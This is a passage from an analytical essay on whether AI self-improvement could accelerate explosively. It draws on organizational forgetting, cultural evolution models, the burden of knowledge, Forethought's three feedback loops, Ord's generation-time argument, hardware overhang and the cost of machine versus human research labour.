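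There is stronger evidence for forgetting from the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the direct labour hours for each of the 250 planes. The hours fell along an ordinary learning curve until plane 112, which took about a sixth as much labour as the first. Then they started to rise, which such a curve can't explain.

Benkard considered several other explanations. There was a strike in late 1977, but hours per plane peaked more than two years after it ended. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. Allowing experience to fade explained the hours much better. It added only one parameter to the model and cut the unexplained variation (the sum of squared errors) from 12.9 to 2.9. In Benkard's preferred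 estimates, Lockheed kept 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, so about 61 per cent survived a year.

If a company retains 96 per cent of its experience each month and builds planes at a steady rate, its experience will level off at 25 months' worth of output. That would be about 88 planes at Lockheed's highest annual output of 42, and about 8 at its lowest of 4. In this model, a firm can keep improving only if it keeps increasing its rate of production.

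Benkard could detect forgetting only because Lockheed's output varied so widely. Military aircraft programmes usually run at a steady pace, and Benkard points out that their data might fit a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting just as well as a 25 per cent learning rate with 5 per cent forgetting. Similarly, a smooth record of AI progress could come from moderate learning with good retention or from fast learning with poor retention, and a better memory would affect the two cases very differently.

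Lockheed's production experience was also partly specific to each version of its aircraft. In 1978 it introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, built in the same plants as the others. Benkard estimates that only about 70 per cent of the production tasks overlapped. Aircraft executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency can set productivity back, because they disrupt workers' routines. Companies therefore leave a working process alone for as long as they can, so here the effort to retain knowledge directly slows improvement.

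Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get them back. Its union contract also gave senior workers first claim on vacancies, so filling one job could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. The 39 per cent figure therefore does not mean that individual workers forgot that share of their skills in a year.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the effect of people forgetting from the effect of their leaving. They used records of ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which show the performance of individual paramedics. Staff turnover accounted for twice as much of the organizations' forgetting as the decay of individual skills did. They also argue that failing to record experience can worsen both effects, since existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories and new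 staff have nothing to learn from.

### Skills that die out

Turnover also affects whole societies, since everyone eventually dies and someone else has to learn what they knew. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a model of this process to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists at Rocky Cape found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 500 years later.

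In Henrich's model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than the expert, typically by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky few do better. The next generation then copies the best of those. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the skill lost in copying. The second is the gain from choosing the best person to learn from, and it rises with N because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional.

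Suppose a skill is hard to copy, with an α of 8 and a β of 1. With 5,000 learners, average skill rises by about 1.1 units a generation. With 800, Henrich's estimate of the effective number in Tasmania, it falls by about 0.7. The break-even point is about 1,700 learners. For an easier skill with an α of 6, the break-even point is only about 230, so the average skill of 800 learners would keep improving. Henrich uses this difference to explain why Tasmanian stone tools seem to have become slightly better while more complex technologies disappeared.

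The benefit of a larger population grows slowly, because N enters the formula through its logarithm. In this example, each time α rises by one unit, the group needs 2.7 times as many learners to keep its skills from declining. If more advanced skills are harder to copy, a society of a given size can sustain skills only up to some level of difficulty, and a tenfold increase in population raises that level by 2.3 units.

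Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the historical evidence. In the model, the effect of population size disappears if people learn only from their parents, or if they copy whatever is most common. Studies of small societies suggest that parents are often the main teachers. The critics also say that bone points are the only kind of artefact that we can be sure Tasmanians abandoned. People made these points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make.

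The critics also counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as local environmental risk. Two found the predicted link with complexity and six did not. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) did find that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But even a positive result is ambiguous, because larger societies tend to have more specialists, who may become more skilled simply by practising one craft.

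*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, points out that the 2004 paper already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the break-even population stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody ever copies the best. The reply also argues that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which a census does not measure when neighbouring groups are in contact. This is a fair defence of the model, though it makes the theory much harder to test on the distant past. The reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so it does not answer the point about bone tools.

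Laboratory results are mixed too. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which paper planes flew further over successive generations when each participant could learn from one earlier plane, and did not improve when they could learn from two or four. The larger groups produced better planes to copy, but participants could not make use of them. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes may have overloaded their working memory.

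Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a society loses skills when it shrinks. The model's arithmetic still holds where its assumptions do. It shows how a group can produce new ideas in every generation and still lose skill overall, because copying loses more than the new ideas add.

### The burden of knowledge

Even if a society loses no knowledge, its people still have to learn it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) observes that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth equation appears above.) Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

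Suppose a researcher has 40 years to study and work, and needs 10 of them to reach the frontier. That leaves 30 years for making discoveries. If the amount to learn doubles, only 20 years are left, a third less. The researcher could instead learn half the field in 10 years, but would then need a colleague who knew the other half. Jones gives the microprocessor as one example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but did not really know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

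Jones looked for both responses in American patents. The records for 1975 to 1999 cover 2.1 million patents and list the inventors' names but not their ages. Jones therefore matched names and postcodes against a public website of birth dates and found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors with a postcode. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the trend was upward in all 36 fields of technology. Among inventors who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents.

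The age figures are less reliable than the others because the matched inventors were not a random sample. Jones also measured the depth of knowledge in a field by counting the earlier patents that each new one cites, directly or indirectly. Deeper fields had larger teams and narrower specialists, but surprisingly, their inventors did not start any later. Jones attributes this to people choosing their fields. If one field required much more study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, so the time spent on education evens out across fields, and people in deeper fields specialize more instead of studying longer.

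In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Jones also finds that innovators are productive for a shrinking part of their lives, which reduces their lifetime output if nothing else changes. Rich countries have far more researchers than they used to, but their productivity growth has not sped up, and the burden of knowledge is one possible reason.

In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge affects growth in much the same way as a shortage of easy discoveries, so productivity statistics alone can't separate the two. The difference matters for forecasts about AI because, as Thorstad points out, retaining knowledge better would not create more easy discoveries. The team sizes and ages suggest that the burden of knowledge is part of the explanation, but they don't show how large a part.

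### How much of this applies to machines

The main causes of knowledge loss among people look avoidable for a machine. Turnover was the larger source of forgetting in the ambulance data, but an organization that relies on software does not lose its skills when an employee resigns, because it can keep a copy. A new copy also starts with everything the original had learned, so it does not need years to reach the frontier of knowledge. A company can also buy more storage space, which it cannot do for a human brain.

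Exact copying would also change Henrich's model. If every copy is perfect, α and β are both zero and skill does not change, because it improves in that model only when a copy happens to turn out better than the original. But a machine could keep an exact backup and experiment on other copies. It would then have variation without the loss, which no human society has had, and could use every success as the starting point for the next attempt.

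K, as defined here, counts only knowledge that a system can use, and a stored file may not qualify. Lockheed made no major changes to its process during production, yet the hours per plane still rose, because much of what mattered was in the workers' practised skill. Jones describes people as absorbing information at a limited rate, and a machine also needs time and computing power to find the right record, read it and work out how it applies. If a machine can file 1,000 findings a month but learn to use only 50, after a year it will have stored 12,000 and be able to use 600. Buying more disks would raise its storage capacity and backups would prevent losses, but its growth would still be linear if it kept learning to use only 50 a month.

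The main disagreement is over whether that rate would stay fixed, since a cap that rises in proportion to the system's level would not necessarily hold it back. Experiments on neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI, give some evidence of how much these systems can store and how easily they forget.

Redesigning a machine can also lose knowledge, and backups can't prevent this. Copying a trained network's internal settings copies its skills, but the settings generally work only in a network of the same design. Some of what a machine learns while improving itself will be about its own design, such as which settings work and which faults to expect, and that knowledge loses value when the design changes. If 70 per cent of it carried over each time, as with the tasks on Lockheed's new model, a machine that redesigned itself every month would still be using less than 2 per cent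 of its original know-how about its design after a year. Its knowledge of mathematics would be unaffected, but more frequent redesigns would require it to relearn faster how to improve its designs.

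## How hardware and software improvements differ in speed

How often a machine can redesign itself depends on which part is changing. New software can run on existing computers, but a factory must produce a better chip in quantity before it is useful, and a large increase in the number of chips requires new factories. Two changes that make an AI more capable by the same amount can therefore take very different amounts of time to affect the next round of research.

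Suppose each round of improvement doubles what a system can do. If a round of software work takes three months, the system completes 12 rounds in three years and improves 4,096-fold. If each round needs a new generation of chips and takes nine months, it completes four and improves 16-fold. If each round needs a new factory and takes three years, it completes one and improves only twofold.

### Three loops and their delays

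Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, data and anything else that doesn't need new hardware. In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of chip designers such as NVIDIA and chip makers such as TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

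The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. It expresses room for improvement as effective compute, which counts software efficiency gains as extra computing power. The last column gives the chance that the loop would keep accelerating by itself if there were no regulation, conflict or other human obstacles.

| Loop | Delay in each round | Room for improvement | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
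| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | a trillionfold | 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print chips | a millionfold | 65% |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 100,000-fold | 80% |

The software figure combines two estimates. If training the first AI to match the best humans takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, and a person learns with about 10²⁴, then learning as efficiently as a person would save a factor of 100,000. The remaining factor of ten million is for going beyond the brain, and is very uncertain. In chip technology, the present kind of chip is likely to improve only a hundredfold. The rest of the gain would mean approaching Landauer's limit, a physical minimum on the energy that ordinary computation uses. Chip production could grow by a further factor of a billion if solar panels in space captured all of the Sun's energy.

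A trillionfold gain in effective compute may produce a less dramatic gain in ability. Forethought estimates that, if the recent relationship between compute and ability continues, the software loop has room for about four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. Chip technology would add about two more jumps, and chip production would add between two and five.

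Software improvement has the shortest delay of the loops, but it is also the least likely to keep accelerating. A loop accelerates only if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles its output. Chip production almost meets this condition automatically, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises output further. Scarce raw materials could reduce these returns. Doubling the effort in software research doesn't automatically double the output, because the returns depend on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a formula in which a fixed stock of chips would cap research output however much labour the machines supplied.

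Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, since the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect all the training data they need from their own staff. It expects chip research to come later, partly because much of the specialists' knowledge is practised skill, as it was at Lockheed, and is passed from master to apprentice. It expects chip production to come last because that needs capable robots.

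Forethought draws three scenarios from these estimates and finds each fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip design can't sustain acceleration, so progress begins at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as AI and robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software improves very fast but slows after a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops start slowly afterwards. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold, and AI becomes capable enough to shorten the hardware delays before software progress slows.

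Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and Forethought thinks it could conceivably double every day eventually. Developers can test some adjustments to a trained model within a day, and fruit flies, which have small brains, can double in number within days. But if effective compute doubled daily, the software loop would use up its trillionfold gain in 40 days. Developers would also eventually run out of such adjustments, and the time needed to train a new model would again limit progress.

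### Engineers who use chips and engineers who run on them

A faster chip can have a weak or a strong effect on the next one, depending on what does the research. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the weak effect to a single bond whose owner spends the interest. Yudkowsky likens this bond to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A compiler that optimizes its own code becomes faster, but running it again brings no further gain. By contrast, a bondholder who earned 5 per cent interest and reinvested 80 per cent of it would see his holding grow by 4 per cent every year.

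In his view, chips designed by human engineers are closer to the single bond, and chips designed by simulated engineers who run on those chips are like the reinvested interest. To derive the growth curve for the simulated engineers, suppose that chip speed, s, doubles with every 18 months of research. If we measure time in units of about 26 months, s = e^t. For human engineers, t is both calendar time and the time they have spent on research.

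For simulated engineers the two come apart. Let y be the research time they have experienced. A chip running at speed s gives them s years of thought in each calendar year, so dy/dt = s. The quality of the chips depends on how much research the engineers have done, so s = e^y, and therefore

dy/dt = e^y.

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt. If y is zero at the start, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t), and chip speed is 1/(1 − t). Both go to infinity at t = 1, or after about 26 months. This is Roth's model with f as an exponential. Chip speed follows the same hyperbola as when recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

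The version of the story with separate doublings takes 36 months to reach infinity. This is ten months longer than in the equation, because the engineers keep their old chips until each doubling is complete instead of upgrading continuously.

Yudkowsky had guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years ahead would shorten the 18-month doubling time by only about a month. He then repeats the test with simulated engineers, who would think 64 times as fast if they received chips six doublings ahead. Research that used to take 18 months would take about nine days. The engineers might notice only that the outside world seemed to move more slowly.

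Running simulated engineers faster would shorten delays but not remove them. If human engineers would wait ten years for a breakthrough, simulated engineers would wait ten years of their own time, which is about eight weeks on the calendar at 64 times human speed. Work that involves handling equipment also depends on the speed of robot arms and sensors, which Yudkowsky assumes will keep up. A chip factory might not keep up, and then the physical work would cause most of the delay. Yudkowsky says the scenario is not "the tiniest bit realistic" and that it avoids the more interesting case of smarter minds.

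His guess about the human engineers may be too low. Jed, a commenter who had worked in process engineering at Intel, replied that more computing power did speed up the work, probably by a large and roughly proportional amount. Designers simulate the slowest signal paths on a chip, and better simulations let them use smaller safety margins. Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead could make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But component size limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and shrinking the components takes many physical experiments, so Jed cautiously assumed no speed-up there. On these assumptions, Intel would complete far more designs without fitting many more transistors on each chip.

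*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the argument that followed. Hanson thought "recursion" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop in which each factor helps the next. He considered it an open question whether engineers running on their own chips would produce accelerating growth, and said that such loops exist without any acceleration. He also complained that the model left out "the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models".

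Yudkowsky answered that recursion is the difference between a system that follows y = F(t) and one that follows dy/dt = F(y). Switching from the first to the second does not always cause runaway growth. If chip speed rose only as the square root of research time, running the engineers on their own chips would make it rise in a straight line. Hanson still couldn't see where to draw the line, in any realistic model, between the effects Yudkowsky called "tremendous" and those he called "fractional".

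The test at least puts the two cases on one scale, with growth about 6 per cent faster in one and 64 times as fast in the other. Real systems could fall anywhere between. Hanson's complaint about the missing items is harder to answer. The equation assumes that chips would keep doubling with every 18 months of the engineers' time, but Thorstad's evidence shows that the historical doublings came from a growing research effort. With a fixed number of simulated engineers, F would grow more slowly than exponentially, and the runaway might not happen.

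The two also disagreed about a real attempt at a software loop. In 1962, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky argued that the tools didn't speed up the team's engineering enough to produce further gains. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If Hanson is right, a small group can be excellent at improving its own tools and still grow slowly, because most of the knowledge it needs comes from elsewhere.

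### Solomonoff's growing community

Ord credits a similar series to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a version in which AI researchers take two years to double computing speed, one year to double it again, then six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, does not actually use this series. It appears in a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Solomonoff's own model is about machines becoming cheaper and more numerous. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending. Then

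dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Solomonoff chooses the constant A so that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and the c² term makes growth hyperbolic.

If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, R is 1 and c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because the machines keep lowering the price of new machines.

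Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, though he still thought the community could grow a hundredfold in about 11 years. He most doubted that the cost of computing would keep falling, a decline that had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, since its parts could share ideas far better than separate people can. This is the opposite of the duplicated effort in Jones's equation.

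In the equations, money immediately turns into working researchers, and their discoveries immediately lower the price of the next machine. If each new chip factory took time to build, the same spending and returns would produce slower growth.

### How the length of a round limits growth

Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and notes that either could happen without the other. He also gives an example that combines them. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and each successor does the same. Calendar time halves with each generation, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years, and intelligence would rise without limit. The gain per generation stays at 10 per cent, so intelligence rises without limit in that period only because the time between generations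 shrinks.

Ord calls the time one round of self-improvement takes the generation time. He proves that if it can never fall below some fixed minimum above zero, capability stays finite over any finite period. For example, if each round takes at least one month, a system can complete at most 120 rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after ten years, however large the gains are.

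For example, suppose capability A starts at 1 and rises by A² every round. It grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity by the end of the first round. It implicitly assumes that the system can use each tiny gain immediately.

According to Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if the round times add up to a finite total and capability rises above every fixed level as the rounds continue. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years. If capability rises by one point in each round, it becomes infinite at the end of the two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, and the first million take only about 14 years. But their total has no upper limit, so capability never becomes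 infinite, however much each round adds.

A loop that reaches infinity in finite time can still be slow for a very long time, and far less alarming to live through than one that never does. Ord compares two such loops. If both start at a level, A, of 1 and their first round takes one year, they grow as follows. In the first loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A never reaches infinity in finite time, but after four rounds, which take just over two years, it has 620 digits. In the second loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A is about 3.1 after four rounds and reaches infinity after roughly 101 years.

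Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and finding a better way to train models takes months. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, takes seconds. A model could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself never changes.

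If each round improves a system by a fixed percentage and the rounds have a minimum length, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. The table illustrates these phases with invented numbers. Each round brings a 10 per cent gain, and once AI begins to help, each round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Phase | Length of a round | Growth |
|---|---|---|
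| People do the research | 12 months | 10% a year |
| AI shortens the rounds | falls from 12 months to 1 | tenfold over about nine years, at a rising rate |
| Rounds are at their minimum | 1 month | about threefold a year |
| Capability nears its ceiling | 1 month | slows towards zero |

If the rounds had no minimum length, they would keep shortening and add up to ten years, at which point capability would be infinite. With the one-month minimum, the system is only about 23 times better than at the start of the second phase. A six-month minimum would reduce growth in the third phase to 21 per cent a year. The eventual ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, a lack of training data, or the system's growing complexity.

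Retention could also matter in the first account, because present-day models absorb most of what they know through training, and a limit on how fast they can learn would set a minimum length for each round. A system that became twice as good at making discoveries might then gain more in each round, but it could not complete rounds any faster.

Growth that never reaches infinity can still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

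### Spare hardware

Hardware takes longer to improve than software, but it can also improve while software is stuck. There may therefore be enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses its title phrase for this situation.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from the familiar forecast that cheap hardware will exceed the power of the human brain within several decades and that human-level software will follow within another two. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, argues that whether hardware or software is ready first also affects how abrupt the growth would be. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies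 until hardware gets cheaper, so growth begins at roughly the pace of hardware improvement. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, so the makers can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones.

Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. If the software is ready as soon as a project can afford the hardware for one human-level AI, the project must wait 18 months before the same money will run two. If the software arrives 15 years later, the same money will run 1,024 on the first day. Sandberg concludes that people pessimistic about software should expect a late but very sharp explosion, and that it is hard to argue for a late and smooth one.

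As evidence that software was the obstacle, he noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. This evidence looks weaker now, because much of the progress in AI since 2010 has come from training neural networks on far more hardware. He also argued that research has steps that people must do in order, so 10,000 researchers probably can't achieve in one year what 1,000 can in ten. That argument counts partly against his own conclusion, because if more researchers don't speed up software research much, a thousand extra copies of an AI researcher won't either. Spare hardware would help more if it were used to make each copy think faster.

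Grace's objection to untapped resources also applies to hardware, because a project should already have bought any extra computers that were cheap and useful. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same objection, but allows an exception if large gains from more hardware suddenly become possible, for instance because someone discovers one crucial algorithm.

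Even a developer that left no computers idle could have spare capacity after training a model. Training takes much more computing power than running one copy, so the same machines can then run a great many copies. AI Impacts replies that these would mostly replace copies of a slightly worse model. Easy copying can make a sudden jump in ability matter more, but it doesn't explain why ability would jump.

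Later critics of the idea that full use of hardware keeps change gradual have tried to supply that explanation. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. Its example is the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence, which was gradual even though the results were not. If AI has a similar threshold, a small improvement could have large effects even if the hardware was already fully in use.

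Grace's reply is a good reason to doubt that a leading AI company would have many idle chips, since these companies already spend heavily on computing. It is less effective against arguments based on gains in software efficiency. If a new method let each copy run on a tenth of the computing power, the company could run ten times as many copies on the machines it already had.

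## The price of machine labour against hired engineers

A company that can run ten times as many copies of its AI still has to pay for the computing power they use, and it could spend that money on hiring engineers instead. Which option is cheaper can change the shape of the growth curve, even if nothing else about the research changes.

### A budget for people or machines

Suppose a company has a daily engineering budget B and pays each engineer a daily wage w. It can hire B/w engineers, however good its AI becomes. If each engineer improves the AI by the same amount every day, the AI improves at a constant rate.

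Now suppose machines can do the same work. Let A be the AI's efficiency, the amount of engineering it does per unit of computing power, and let c be the cost of a machine engineer-day when A is 1. A machine engineer-day then costs c/A, so the budget B buys BA/c of them. Doubling A halves the price, which gives the company twice as much labour and makes A improve twice as fast. Switching from hired engineers to machines is therefore enough to produce the proportional growth of the first account.

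In an example with invented numbers, an engineer costs $2,000 a day, a machine engineer-day costs $8,000 when A is 1, and the company spends $1 million a day. It can hire 500 engineers or buy 125 machine engineer-days, so it hires engineers. Machine labour costs the same as human labour at A = 4 and less above that. At A = 8, a machine engineer-day costs $1,000, so the same budget buys 1,000 of them, twice as many as the engineers it could hire.

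If 500 engineers raise A by one point a year, A goes from 1 to 4 in three years. The company then switches to machines, and A doubles every 2.8 years. The switch would be easy to miss at the time, because at A = 4 the budget buys the same amount of labour either way. A year later, A would be about 5.1, compared with 5.0 if the company had kept its engineers.

The example assumes that the budget and the price of computing power stay fixed, and that machines can replace people completely. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

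If the company earns money in proportion to A and spends it on more machine labour, B rises along with A. Labour then grows as A², and in the example A reaches infinity four years after the switch. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman offers a parable that should make us wary of this step. A manufacturer hires engineers, their work raises its profits, and it spends the profits on more engineers. Companies do grow this way, but none has taken over the world. The loop ends when the next group of engineers brings in less than it costs.

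One reader suggested the East India Company as a near miss. Another replied that we already know companies stop growing because antitrust law restrains them and large staffs are hard to manage, so adding junior programmers can slow a project down. The same reader noted that a coding assistant makes an experienced programmer faster without adding another person to manage. The parable also leaves out changes in the price of labour. The manufacturer's engineers cost as much as before however successful it becomes, whereas an AI company that improves its product makes its own labour cheaper. Newman's example is therefore good evidence that reinvesting profits doesn't guarantee explosive growth, but weaker evidence about a company whose product does the research.

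Better AI could raise demand for chips, and with it the price of computing. If that price rises as fast as A, then c/A never falls and the company gains nothing by waiting. Owning the chips doesn't avoid this cost, since the company could have used them for something else or rented them out.

A machine's price also depends on the task. Toby Ord has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, helps mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, which cost more to produce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out in a reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Both could be right, because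 the price of work that machines could already do last year may fall quickly while the hardest work they can do stays expensive, and a company trying to automate frontier research needs the hardest work.

Poor retention also raises the price. If a machine forgets a project every night and spends half of each day's computing power rereading it, a full day's useful work costs twice as much. In the example, machines would then become cheaper than people at A = 8 instead of A = 4.

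Because of complications like these, an hourly rate for machines can mislead. METR (2026) proposed a different comparison, between the results that people and agents achieve for the same money, counting both labour and the computing power that their experiments use. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.)

### Work that still needs people

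Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of machines to people when machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to people. At an elasticity of zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. At 1, the share of its budget that it spends on each stays the same when their relative price changes. The example above assumed an infinite elasticity, which is why the company replaced all its engineers at once.

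A standard formula for output is Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where M is machine labour, H is human labour and ρ is 1 minus the reciprocal of the elasticity. The table shows how output changes when M rises from 1 to 100 and H stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, starting from 1 | Limit with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |
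| Infinite | 50.5 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1, the number of people limits output however many machines the company runs. Above 1, output has no such limit, though the need for people may still slow its growth. Economists use the same measure for how well researchers can replace computing power, but its value there is disputed.

In Thorstad's example of a slow step, making nine-tenths of the work instantaneous gave a tenfold limit. A large but finite speed-up comes close to that limit. Suppose a project takes ten days, and one of them needs people. If machines do the other nine days' work 100 times faster, the project takes 1.09 days, which is about nine times faster. (This is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, and weights of 0.1 for people and 0.9 for machines.) Making the machines ten times faster again would speed the project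 up by only another 8 per cent. Cutting the human part from a day to a tenth of a day instead would help far more, making the project about 50 times faster than at the start.

We can add the same limit to the cost model. Each engineer-day of finished work now needs a tenth of a day from a person, which costs $200, and nine-tenths of a day from a machine, which costs $7,200/A. The total is still $2,000 at A = 4, but it can never fall below $200, so the budget never buys more than ten times its original labour. The table compares three companies that begin at A = 1. The two that use machines switch to them in year 3.

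| Year | People only | Machines replace people completely | A tenth of the work needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 23 | 19 |
| 20 | 21 | 280 | 71 |
| 30 | 31 | about 3,400 | 145 |

In the last column, growth looks almost exponential for several years after the switch, then gradually becomes linear again, at ten times the original rate. In year 10, an observer would struggle to tell the last two columns apart. To sustain exponential growth, the company would have to keep reducing the share of work that needs people.

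Newman raised two problems with that remaining share when he discussed his essay with readers. That work may be the most sophisticated part of the job, which only senior researchers can do, so the people whose work machines take over can't move into it. And people who give up the lower-level work may lose their feel for how the systems work and gradually get worse at the rest. This would be a failure of human retention, much like the one at Lockheed. One reader who worked at OpenAI agreed that freed staff might not be able to move, but doubted that it would change the forecasts much.

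### OpenAI's use of its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference, which is the computing a trained model does when it is in use. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the API prices it charges outside developers, so they don't show what the usage cost OpenAI itself.

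OpenAI also added up how long the agents ran across its whole research organization and converted the total into eight-hour workdays. Before June, this was less than the total for human labour, but by mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day and notes that several agents can run at once. An agent might do a week of human work in eight hours or produce nothing useful, so 3.1 agent-workdays of running time could represent much more or much less than 3.1 days of human work.

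Dividing $600 by 3.1 would understate the price of an agent-workday, because $600 is the median researcher's spending and 3.1 describes the whole organization. Average spending must be well above the median. The top tenth of users, at $7,000 or more each, add at least $700 to the average, and the next 40 per cent add at least another $240.

These figures also count everyone in the research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the usage data include most of their agents but not all. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for all of the increase. OpenAI says its researchers' impressions and its data both suggest a meaningful acceleration, but it doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

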